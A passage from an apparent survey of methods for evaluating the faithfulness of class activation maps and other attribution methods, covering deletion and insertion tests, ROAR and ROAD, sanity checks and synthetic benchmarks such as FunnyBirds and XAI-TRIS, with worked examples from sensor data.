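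The two tests can also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion starts from the real image, so the inputs in its early steps still resemble the network's training data. Insertion starts from an arbitrary baseline, and a spread-out map does well because some secondary information is restored early.

Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, found a similar split for networks that label every pixel of an image. A method similar to Grad-CAM did best on insertion, and a method that masks one grid square at a time did best on deletion. The second result is unsurprising because that method builds its map from nearly the same measurement used in the deletion test. Sakib and colleagues decided not to rank methods by insertion alone.

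*TimeREISE* (2022) applies the deletion and insertion tests to time series, with mean values as the baseline for insertion. The noisy, spiky maps of gradient methods did better on insertion than on deletion, perhaps because restoring scattered points is enough to show the rough shape of a curve.

### Average drop and the maps that fool it

Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, introduced a quicker test that needs only one altered image. It multiplies each pixel by its map value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright. If $m$ is the rescaled map and $P_c$ the probability of the class, the drop for one image is

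$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; P_c(x) - P_c(x \odot m)\big)}{P_c(x)}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The average over many images is the average drop, and a low value is good. A companion measure counts how often the masked image raises the network's confidence. Oh and Noh's test on birds and cars works the same way.

On the sign-language images, the average drop was 53.7% for Grad-CAM and 97.4% for Grad-CAM++, although their deletion areas were fairly close. Ahmed and Syfullah explain that the Grad-CAM++ maps cover only the fingers and so discard context that the network uses. That may be true, but a broader map also has an advantage because it leaves more of the picture visible, regardless of what the network uses.

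A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the picture unchanged and gets a perfect average drop of zero. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, demonstrated the problem with Fake-CAM, a map that gives nearly every pixel the same high value. They proposed combining average drop with two other measures. Complexity is, in effect, the average map value, and should be low. Coherency is the correlation between the original map and a new map computed for the masked image, and should be high. The combined score, ADCC, is their harmonic mean:

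$$\mathrm{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{Coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\mathrm{Complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\mathrm{AD}}}$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any of its parts is low. One part is 1 − complexity, and Fake-CAM's complexity is close to 1, so its ADCC is close to 0.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, found a trivial map that gets past this safeguard. Their HalfCAM gives every pixel the value 0.5, except one with 0 and another with 1. Multiplying a photograph by this map only dims it, and networks usually still recognise a dimmed photograph. HalfCAM is the same for every image, so its coherency is 1, and its complexity is 0.5. If dimming lowers the network's confidence by 10%, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11), or about 0.73.

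They compared HalfCAM, a map of random values and a map of ones (with a single zero) with real methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of the real methods. (The formula they print for average drop divides by the confidence on the masked image, which would allow drops above 100%. This is probably a slip.)

Some researchers have stopped using average drop. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues leave it out because of a published criticism and report deletion and insertion instead.

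### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that the network was never trained on half-erased photographs. Its confidence may fall because the input is unlike its training data, rather than because the removed pixels mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there.

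They therefore proposed remove and retrain (ROAR), which works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

One test removes the input features that a map ranks highest and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. The larger the fall, the better the map is judged to be. In an artificial task with 16 features, only four of them informative, a ranking placed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining the model on the altered inputs, accuracy fell quickly, which wrongly suggested that the ranking was good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

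On three photograph collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking or a simple edge detector, which ignores the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of several noisy copies of an image, did far better.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Retraining also replaces the network that the map was supposed to explain. Suppose two sensors record the same movement and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map highlights the first sensor, but after its removal a new network can learn the task from the second. Accuracy then stays the same, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features is gone, so they measure it at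 several levels of removal.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem: filling the removed pixels with one colour leaves a visible hole, and a new network can learn from the hole's shape. Suppose the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map marks as important removes the object but leaves a hole on the same side, so the new network can still infer the class. On CIFAR-10, a network given only the shapes of the removed areas, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

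Their own test, remove and debias (ROAD), fills in the removed pixels less conspicuously. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of their values together. It then adds a little noise so a network cannot easily recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

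The test can remove the most relevant pixels first, which should lower accuracy quickly, or the least relevant first, which should hardly lower it. With a single fill colour and retraining, the two orders gave nearly uncorrelated rankings of eight attribution methods (rank correlation −0.01). One version of integrated gradients came last of four in one order and first in the other. With the new filling method, the correlation rose to 0.61.

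Retraining also made little difference to the rankings once the holes were less visible. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

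Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours (imputation) keeps the original network, but it does not fully remove the information. A plain patch of wing or sky can be rebuilt almost exactly, so removing it seems harmless even if the network relied on it. Rong and colleagues tested how well imputation hides the removal on pixels scattered at random. Pixels removed according to a class activation map form solid blocks instead, which imputation fills with a smooth blur that is easier to notice.

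Medical scans make the objection more serious because fine texture matters. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared two versions of their method on brain scans, one using only the last layer and one adding a finer map from an earlier layer. The finer version had almost the same insertion area (0.847 against 0.845) but a worse deletion area (0.510 against 0.453). They attribute the worse deletion result to the unnatural scans that deletion creates. They may be right, but both versions were tested with the same kind of alteration, so the finer map could also rank what the network used less accurately.

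### Why blurred maps score well

Both ROAR and ROAD can reward a map's shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed parts of bird photographs in two ways that use no information about any network. One removed random pixels and the other a single random rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies after retraining:

| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
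|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

By the standard of ROAR, the rectangle is a much better explanation, although neither explains anything.

They then blurred maps from real attribution methods and some simple control maps. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby did almost as well.

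A less informative map can get a better ROAR score. Suppose the class depends only on the first of two features, and the map ranks the first feature higher for some networks and the second higher for others. Replacing every map with one that ranks the first feature higher improves the average score, because removing that feature always destroys the class information. But the new map is the same for every network, so it cannot show which feature a particular network used.

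If a map is noisy, blurring it may rank the regions more accurately by averaging neighbouring values, even though this discards information. An improvement after blurring therefore does not prove that the test is wrong. The random rectangle is stronger evidence against the test because it contained nothing to improve.

This matters when comparing class activation maps with methods that score single pixels. A class activation map stretched from 7 × 7 positions is already smooth, and Song and colleagues found no clear benefit from blurring Grad-CAM maps further. A pixel-level map may score worse merely because its highest values are scattered. The same effect could explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects.

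### Testing the tests on coloured shapes

To find out which of these scores to trust, Domeniconi and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, rotation and position, and some are very small. All six classes share the same range of backgrounds, so the background cannot help predict the class. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on test images with new backgrounds.

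They applied ten attribution methods, including five related to class activation maps, and measured how closely each map matched the true location of the shape. They then calculated how strongly each test's score correlated with this match. Average drop had the lowest correlation of all the tests. The highest belonged to their own score, ARCC, which takes the formula for ADCC and replaces the part based on average drop with ROAD:

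$$\mathrm{ARCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{Coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\mathrm{Complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}}}$$

ROAD here is the network's confidence after removing the least relevant pixels minus its confidence after removing the most relevant ones, averaged over removals of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. HalfCAM hardly ranks the pixels, so removing those it marks as least relevant tends to have a similar effect to removing those it marks as most relevant, and ROAD is low. On the ImageNet photographs, all three trivial maps scored low on both ROAD and ARCC.

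On FunnyBirds, a second artificial dataset, ARCC and ROAD were about equally good, and average drop again came last. ARCC's lead over ROAD on the shapes may be partly due to the shapes' small size, because its complexity measure gives better scores to compact maps, which are more likely to match small shapes. Domeniconi and colleagues also took the class-activation-type maps from an early, detailed stage of each network, so the result may not carry over to the usual coarse maps from the last layer.

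The shape's location is a reasonable but inexact guide to what a faithful map should highlight. A network could distinguish filled squares from filled circles using only the corners, and a faithful map would then leave most of the square dark. To recognise an empty circle, the network may need the background inside the outline. High accuracy shows that the network uses the shape, but not that it uses every pixel of the shape and no pixels outside it.

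Domeniconi and colleagues see ARCC's main advantage in its sensitivity to map values, whereas ROAD depends only on their order. When they raised every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which makes weak areas look almost as strong as the peak, ROAD stayed at 0.71 and ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. This helps catch maps that highlight the whole image. But the penalty comes from ARCC's higher scores for compact, stable maps, not from a measurement of each pixel's contribution, so a faithful map scores worse if the network really uses the whole image. Coherency and ROAD can also both be negative, and ARCC's harmonic mean then makes no sense.

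The same paper uses ARCC to judge its own method, RefineCAM, which multiplies an early layer's map by the maps of later layers. For Grad-CAM++ maps, this raised ARCC from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer. Multiplying several values between 0 and 1 tends to make a map more compact, which directly raises ARCC, so the gains are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that their shapes lack the variety of natural scenes.

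### A masked position hides all its input features

Even a perfect test of this kind would not show which input feature at a position mattered. Removing a pixel removes its red, green and blue values together, and removing a time step from a recording of a racket stroke removes all six sensor readings.

Consider a single time step with two sensors, both reading 1, and a baseline of 0. Here are five ways in which a network could compute its score from them, with the drop in score that each kind of masking causes:

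| Score | Mask the first sensor | Mask the second sensor | Mask the whole time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Masking the time step lowers the score from 1 to 0 in every row. A deletion test on whole time steps therefore cannot show whether a network uses only the first sensor, uses only the second, needs both, or needs either one. The same is true of insertion, average drop, ROAD and ROAR whenever they treat all the readings at a position alike.

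A network can compute the maximum in the last row exactly, as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. This row is the easiest to misread because removing one reading changes nothing, as in the earlier example where either sensor was enough. Someone who masked only single sensors would conclude that neither mattered.

Redundancy also affects deletion and insertion tests on single features. For the maximum, removing the readings one at a time gives scores of 1, 1 and 0, and restoring them gives 0, 1 and 1. The area under each curve is 0.75, which is poor for deletion and good for insertion. For the minimum, the scores are 1, 0 and 0 for deletion and 0, 0 and 1 for insertion, so both areas are 0.25, which is good for deletion and poor for insertion. The order of the two sensors makes no difference in either case, so these results reflect how the network combines the readings, not the quality of the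 map.

### Masking one sensor, then two

To test a claim about a sensor, one has to mask that sensor and leave the others in place. A practical procedure starts with the window of time that the map highlights. Masking all sensors in the window, and comparing the result with other windows of the same length, shows whether the window mattered. Masking one sensor at a time within it then gives a drop $d_j$ for each sensor $j$, and masking two together gives a drop $d_{jk}$ for each pair. The useful quantity is the difference

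$$E_{jk} = d_{jk} - d_j - d_k$$

If the two sensors' contributions to the score add up, $E_{jk}$ is zero, as for the average in the table. For the maximum, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, because either sensor can replace the other. For the minimum, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because both sensors are needed. Apart from its sign, $E_{jk}$ is the interaction from the two-sensor example, measured with the rest of the recording kept in place rather than set to the baseline.

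The drops should be measured in the class score, or in its lead over a rival class, not in the probability. Softmax is nonlinear, so two sensors whose contributions to the score simply add together could appear to interact when the drops are measured in probability.

For a racket stroke, testing single sensors and pairs takes 21 runs per window, plus one with the unaltered recording and one with all sensors masked. Testing every possible group takes only 64 runs. For the 37 pressure sensors on the wind turbine blade, testing single sensors and pairs takes 703 runs, and testing every group would take more than 137 billion.

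Masking pairs is not always enough. If the score is the largest of three equal readings, masking any one or two of them changes nothing. Suppose masking all sensors, as in the earlier test of the whole window, lowers the score sharply, but masking any single sensor or pair does not. Then at least three sensors can each keep the score up when the others are masked, and larger groups need testing.

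The values used to fill the gap matter more when the test removes single sensors than when it removes whole positions. Estimating a missing accelerometer reading from the gyroscope would restore the information that the test is supposed to remove. Interpolating linearly between the same sensor's readings before and after the window avoids this, but keeps any slow trend.

Masking a single sensor can also create a combination that never occurs, such as a wrist that rotates fast without accelerating. Masking a whole window keeps the sensors consistent with each other. The single-sensor test is therefore more open to the objection that the model is reacting to unfamiliar input, and a drop that appears with only one kind of filling is weak evidence that the sensor matters.

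Retraining without the sensor does not solve this problem, because it only shows whether the task can be learned without that sensor, and the existing network may still depend on it. One could instead train a new network on recordings with randomly masked sensors, so that masked inputs resemble its training data, but the results would apply only to that network.

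## Tests in which the right answer is known

A drop in the score after masking may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the masked readings. Some researchers have therefore designed tests where they know at least part of the correct map in advance. They destroy what the network has learned, cut its connections to part of the input, or build a dataset whose classes depend on known parts of the input.

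### Why an object's outline is not the right answer

Many photograph collections come with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, which can serve as a stand-in for the correct map. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the map's highlighted region and the object by the total area the two cover. The pointing game only checks whether the map's highest value lies on the object.

Both scores assume that the network recognised the object from the object itself. Draelos and Carin point out that it may have recognised a train from the tracks or a boat from the water. A map that correctly highlights the tracks then scores badly, while one that wrongly highlights the train scores well. They add that nobody can draw the correct regions by hand, because a person who already knew which regions the network used would not need an explanation method.

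In their own tests on PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM had a higher average intersection over union than HiResCAM, with both the ResNet variant (31.8% against 29.1%) and the DenseNet variant (29.4% against 28.9%). Yet in both networks HiResCAM, unlike Grad-CAM, gives exactly what each last-layer position adds to the score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that adding a finer map from an earlier layer raised pointing-game accuracy by 21 percentage points for the smallest targets, but made the deletion result worse on brain scans.

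Localisation scores do suit other purposes, such as weakly supervised segmentation, which aims to outline objects using a network trained only on image labels. The object's outline is the right answer in that task, and Grad-CAM's tendency to spread heat may help, since classifiers often rely on a small part of the object.

Draelos and Carin also accept intersection over union as a way to evaluate the network, provided the map comes from a method proven to be faithful. Low overlap then suggests that the network relies on the background. Their average overlap was low, so they conclude that their networks relied partly on the background.

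That conclusion needs some care because very different maps can get the same score. Suppose an object covers 20 of 100 positions. A map that marks 5 positions, all on the object, scores 5/20 = 25%. A map that marks the whole object and 60 background positions scores 20/80, also 25%. The share of the heat that falls on the object would distinguish them, at 100% for the first map and 25% for the second.

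Overlap is a fairer test of the map when the background cannot help the network. Domeniconi and colleagues, for example, placed coloured shapes on crowded pictures, so any heat far from the shape was an error.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map that explains a network must at least change when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and compared the maps for the same image before and after. In the cascading version, they randomised the layers cumulatively from output to input, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet network. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

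In another test, networks were trained on shuffled labels until each had memorised more than 95% of its training examples. The maps of such a network should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in these tests, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps from these last two methods look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

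With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the shape of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the input. But the signs changed, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The brightness of the heatmap alone doesn't show this change.

Grad-CAM's good result also depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues used four measures, one of which was structural similarity. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar as those of guided backpropagation.

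The toy stroke recogniser shows why a map can change little when weights are randomised and still be correct. Its two filters have the activations 1, 6, 1, 0 and 0, 2, 0, 2, and the class weights 2 and −1 give the smash map 2, 10, 2, −2. If random weights of 1 and 0.5 replace them, the map becomes 1, 7, 1, 1. The peak is still at position 2, and the correlation between the maps is 0.93. The new map is nevertheless correct for the new network, because its values average to that network's score. Other random weights, such as −1 and 1, would move the peak to position 4.

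*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar objection for deep networks. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map leaves the grass dark in both cases. In ResNet-34, shortcuts carry activations past the randomised layers, and the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. Since the network changed so little, its map should not change much either.

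Their other objection concerns structural similarity itself. It compares two maps patch by patch and multiplies two factors. One compares the patches' average values, and the other measures how far their values rise and fall together:

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two patches and $c$ is a small constant. If the two maps are independent random noise with variance 1, their covariance is about zero. With $c = 0.01$, this factor is about 0.005, so the maps count as almost completely different. Pure noise therefore passes nearly perfectly although it explains nothing, and a noisy method has an advantage over a clean one.

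Binder and colleagues also found that rankings from this test conflict with those from occlusion. When they blurred patches of the image, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients. The conflict doesn't show which test is wrong, because removal tests can favour smooth maps for reasons unrelated to the network.

The result of such a test also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that an image from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits contains nothing but the digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so similar maps don't necessarily mean that the method is flawed. They therefore added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. Guided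 backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and both maps differed from a random network's. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on this task, but Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the requirement is too weak to distinguish between most methods.

A clear failure is still informative if the network's output has changed, because a map that stays the same while the scores become random cannot explain those scores. Some relatives of the class activation map also fail this way. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report that maps derived from activations alone, such as Eigen-CAM's, barely change when the final classifier becomes random, as expected from methods that never use the classifier.

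Passing the weight-randomization test shows only that a map depends on the weights. Grad-CAM passed according to Adebayo and colleagues, but it also highlighted areas that the masked VGG network could not use. Reversing the sign of every value in a correct map would not affect the comparison either. Because the test compares whole maps, it cannot establish that a map highlights the right region, sensor or combination of sensors. If a racket stroke's heat strip were copied to all six sensors, the resulting map would change with the weights just as much as the original strip.

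### Grids with disconnected images

A stricter test fixes which parts of the input can influence a score. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, used grids of four photographs, each of which the network had classified with at least 99% confidence on its own. For the class of one photograph, they measured the share of the map's positive values that fell on that photograph. A perfect map scores 1 and an even one 0.25. They compared three settings, which differ in how much of the grid can affect the score:

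| Setting | How the network processes the grid | What can affect the class score |
|---|---|---|
| GridPG | As one ordinary image | All four photographs |
| DiPart | Convolutional layers process the whole grid; a separate classifier pools the positions over each photograph | The photograph, and neighbours within the receptive field |
| DiFull | Convolutional layers and classifier process each photograph separately | Only that photograph |

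The grid pointing game (GridPG), an older test, doesn't guarantee which parts of the image the network used. In one grid with two species of dog, features of the lower right dog influenced the score for the upper left one. A faithful map has to highlight both dogs, and it loses marks for doing so. A map that highlights the rails loses marks in the same way when the train's outline counts as correct.

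DiFull removes this uncertainty. Any heat on the other three photographs is wrong, apart from slight blurring when software stretches the map. Rao and colleagues made the test harder by placing photographs of the same class at the top left and bottom right. A method that highlights everything typical of the class will mark both.

DiPart is closer to an ordinary network, but its guarantee depends on the size of the receptive field. The grids were 448 pixels wide, while ResNet-152, one of the two main networks in the study, has a full receptive field of 1,451 pixels. With this network, any pixel in the grid could in principle affect the DiPart output, though distant pixels probably have little influence. All methods gave similar results on DiPart and DiFull. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), the shorter first version of the study, reports small differences for gradient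 methods, mainly at the input, and attributes them to receptive fields that reach into neighbouring photographs.

On GridPG, Grad-CAM located the right photograph well when applied to the last layer. With VGG19, the other methods that use one weight per feature map, such as Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, still did poorly on about half of the grids. All these methods, including Grad-CAM, did worse on DiFull than on GridPG because they highlighted both copies of the repeated class. A map that marks only the two copies, and marks them equally, scores 0.5.

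Layer-CAM avoided the error because it weights each activation by its own gradient, if positive, and that gradient is zero wherever the network has no connection. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were nearly perfect on DiFull for the same reason.

For example, suppose the stroke recogniser's classifier pools only positions 1 and 2, so the smash score is (2 + 10)/2 = 6. The gradients for the two filters are 1 and −0.5 at these positions and zero at positions 3 and 4. Grad-CAM averages them over all four positions, which gives 0.5 and −0.25, the same weights as when the classifier pooled all four. Its map is still 0.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0, so it highlights position 3, which no longer affects the score. HiResCAM's map is 1, 5, 0, 0, which adds up to the score of 6.

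For a ResNet, though, the cut creates this error. An unmodified ResNet-152 pools all positions equally, so Grad-CAM's averaging causes no error at the last layer. DiFull therefore shows that Grad-CAM fails when a network uses only some positions, but not that it fails on ordinary ResNets. Rao and colleagues suggest that some networks do learn to rely on a fixed region of the image.

Rao and colleagues call a good DiFull result necessary but not sufficient, because the test does not measure where the heat falls within the correct photograph. Uniform heat across all its 224 × 224 pixels scores 1, even if the network used only a dog's ear. The test can distinguish large regions from one another, but it cannot identify a pixel or colour value, or show whether two parts of the photograph mattered separately or together.

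Another experiment by Rao and colleagues shows that single values in a pixel-level map may carry little information even when their sum over a region is informative. On GridPG with VGG19, integrated gradients gave input pixels positive values almost as often outside the correct photograph as inside it. Rao and colleagues then blurred the signed map with a filter 257 pixels wide, slightly wider than one photograph, so that nearby positive and negative values largely cancelled out. The blurred map located the correct photograph better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores across grids from 0.3 to 0.78.

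### FunnyBirds and the removal of parts

It is hard to remove a single feature, such as a beak, cleanly from a real photograph. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of computer-drawn birds whose parts can be removed cleanly. Each bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, attached to a neutral body. The part designs allow 2,592 combinations, of which 50, chosen at random, serve as the species. Viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary.

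Removing a part normally produces an image unlike those the network was trained on. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed a random number of the bird's five parts, from none to all, in half of the training images. When several species matched the remaining parts, the network learned to treat them as equally likely. Because the training images included birds without beaks, the change in score when a beak is removed is much better evidence of the beak's importance than the change when a grey square is pasted over a photograph.

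The single deletion test removes a bird's five parts one at a time and records how far the class score falls. It then ranks the parts twice, once by this drop and once by their heat in the map, and computes the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two rankings. The published score is $(1+\rho)/2$, averaged over 500 birds, so 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means perfect agreement.

The preservation check keeps only the parts that the map marks as important and counts how often the prediction stays the same. Target sensitivity uses two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird. It checks whether each species' map marks the pair that species shares as more important than the other pair, a test on which guessing would score 0.5.

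| Network | Map | Single deletion | Preservation check | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| VGG16 | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Vision transformer | Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Vision transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
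| BagNet | Evidence from each patch | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

ResNet-50 normally ends in global average pooling, so Grad-CAM at its last layer gives the exact contribution of each position to the class score, as a class activation map does. Yet Grad-CAM's single deletion score on ResNet-50 was 0.55, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.1. The correlation was 0.5 on VGG16, where Grad-CAM has no such guarantee. The exact contributions of the last-layer positions evidently did not reveal which parts of the bird they came from.

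BagNet's result fits this explanation. BagNet also averages the evidence from all positions, but each position depends on a patch of only 33 × 33 pixels, and its rank correlation was 0.52. It is a different network, though, and may use the parts differently. Hesse and colleagues found that most methods they could apply to any network did better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50, so part of the difference is probably due to the networks.

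They measure a part's heat by adding up the map values over all its pixels, which may also put coarse maps at a disadvantage. On a smooth map, a large tail gets more heat than a small eye when both are next to equally hot positions, whichever part the network used.

Every method was weak on single deletion. The best of the 24 combinations of network and method scored 0.79. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be bad at ranking parts, or that one importance value per part may be too simple to describe the network. The test also assumes that each part acts individually, which they admit need not be true. If either the beak or the tail is enough to keep the network's score high, removing only one of them doesn't change that score. A map that highlights both would then do poorly on the test, even though the network relies on the pair.

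FunnyBirds thus makes it possible to distinguish one part from another, which DiFull doesn't. But a beak consists of many pixels with three colour values each, and removing it removes them all. The dataset also doesn't force a network to learn interactions. Although a species is a combination of parts, the network can add up separate evidence for each part and choose the species with the highest total.

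The images could still be used to test for interactions. A bird's five parts can be present or absent in 32 combinations, and the network was trained on birds with any number of parts missing. Running all 32 versions of a bird through the network would show whether the beak and tail mattered separately or only together. Hesse and colleagues tested only single parts because most explanation methods also score features individually, and they judged an evaluation beyond that "not yet sensible".

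### Benchmarks with planted interactions

Other datasets contain interactions by design, like the recordings with coinciding patterns that Boniol and colleagues made for dCAM. For *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) created grey images of 64 × 64 pixels with a T-shaped and an L-shaped figure on a noisy background. In their XOR task, both figures appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. One class contains the images where both are brighter or both are darker, and the other contains the rest, so neither figure alone gives any information about the class.

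Each pixel here has a single value, so it is a single input feature, and the right answer can specify individual features. But Clark and colleagues define that answer as the set of all pixels in the two figures. They use the same set for a simpler task, in which an image contains either the T or the L and each figure is informative alone. The same map, with heat on both figures, is therefore perfect in both tasks. The benchmark can show that a method fails to find the members of a combination, but not that it recognises them as a combination.

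They tested sixteen methods across all their tasks and found that popular ones often did no better than random maps or edge detectors. This is a serious result, but they count a pixel as important only if it is related to the class, which is a different standard from faithfulness. Suppose one sensor records signal plus noise, another records the noise alone, and the network subtracts the second from the first. The second sensor is unrelated to the class, so heat on it counts as an error, even though removing it would change the score. They also acknowledge that a network may use only some of the informative pixels.

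*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) reuses these images, including the XOR task, and considers only methods that give each feature its own importance score. The design therefore still can't evaluate importance scores for pairs of features.

In *XAI-Units* (2025), Lee, Wong and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that they know exactly how it computes its output. This is not known for a trained network, even one with perfect accuracy. In one of their networks, a yes-or-no feature determines the weight of a numerical one. Others compute a logical AND or OR. These interaction tests use tabular data. The benchmark's image tests only check whether the heatmap highlights a figure in front of a textured background.

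Even when the mechanism is known, giving each feature a single importance score requires a convention for dividing credit. Suppose a model has a numerical feature and a yes-or-no feature. The numerical feature is 2, and its weight is 3 if the yes-or-no feature is 1, but 1 if the yes-or-no feature is 0. With both features present, the output is 6. Setting only the yes-or-no feature to 0 lowers the output to 2, and setting only the numerical feature to 0 lowers it to 0. With zero baselines, the Shapley values are 4 for the numerical feature and 2 for the yes-or-no feature. Scores of 6 and 0 would also add up to the output.

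Shapley values are the same for AND and OR when both inputs are true, just as they were for two sensors that are both needed and two that can replace each other. A benchmark would have to score the interaction itself to distinguish AND from OR.

Many older benchmarks can't represent such cases. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) notes that several of them assign each feature one relevance for all inputs when they generate the data. With an interaction, relevance can change from one input to the next. For the two-sensor filter $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, the second sensor is necessary when the readings are (1, 1) and irrelevant when they are (2, 0), so no fixed list of important sensors is right for both inputs.

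## What a map justifies saying in medicine and sensor analysis

In JIGSAWS, a dataset of surgeons stitching with a robot, a map that marks moments but not sensors would show a trainee which moments mattered, but not which of the robot's measurements did. The robot records 76 series, thirty times a second. There are 19 for each of the two handles the surgeon moves and 19 for each of the two instruments that follow them: three for position, nine for rotation, six for speed and one for the gripper's angle. Of the 39 recordings, 19 come from novices with less than ten hours of practice, 10 from intermediates and 10 from experts with more than 100 hours.

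In an earlier study, ordinary class activation maps on these data marked one gesture, pulling the suture with the left hand, as typical of novices. Such a map justifies saying that the seconds in which the left hand pulled the suture raised the network's score for "novice", but not that novices hold the gripper at the wrong angle, because the map gives all 76 series the same value at each moment.

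Boniol and colleagues trained a dCNN on the recordings and applied dCAM, which gives each sensor its own row in the map. During the same gesture, the left handle's gripper angle had the most heat. During a second gesture, tightening the suture with the help of the right hand, the right handle's gripper angle and two rotation values stood out. The speeds had little heat anywhere. They conclude that analysts can now recognise "exactly what aspects of the particular gesture are problematic".

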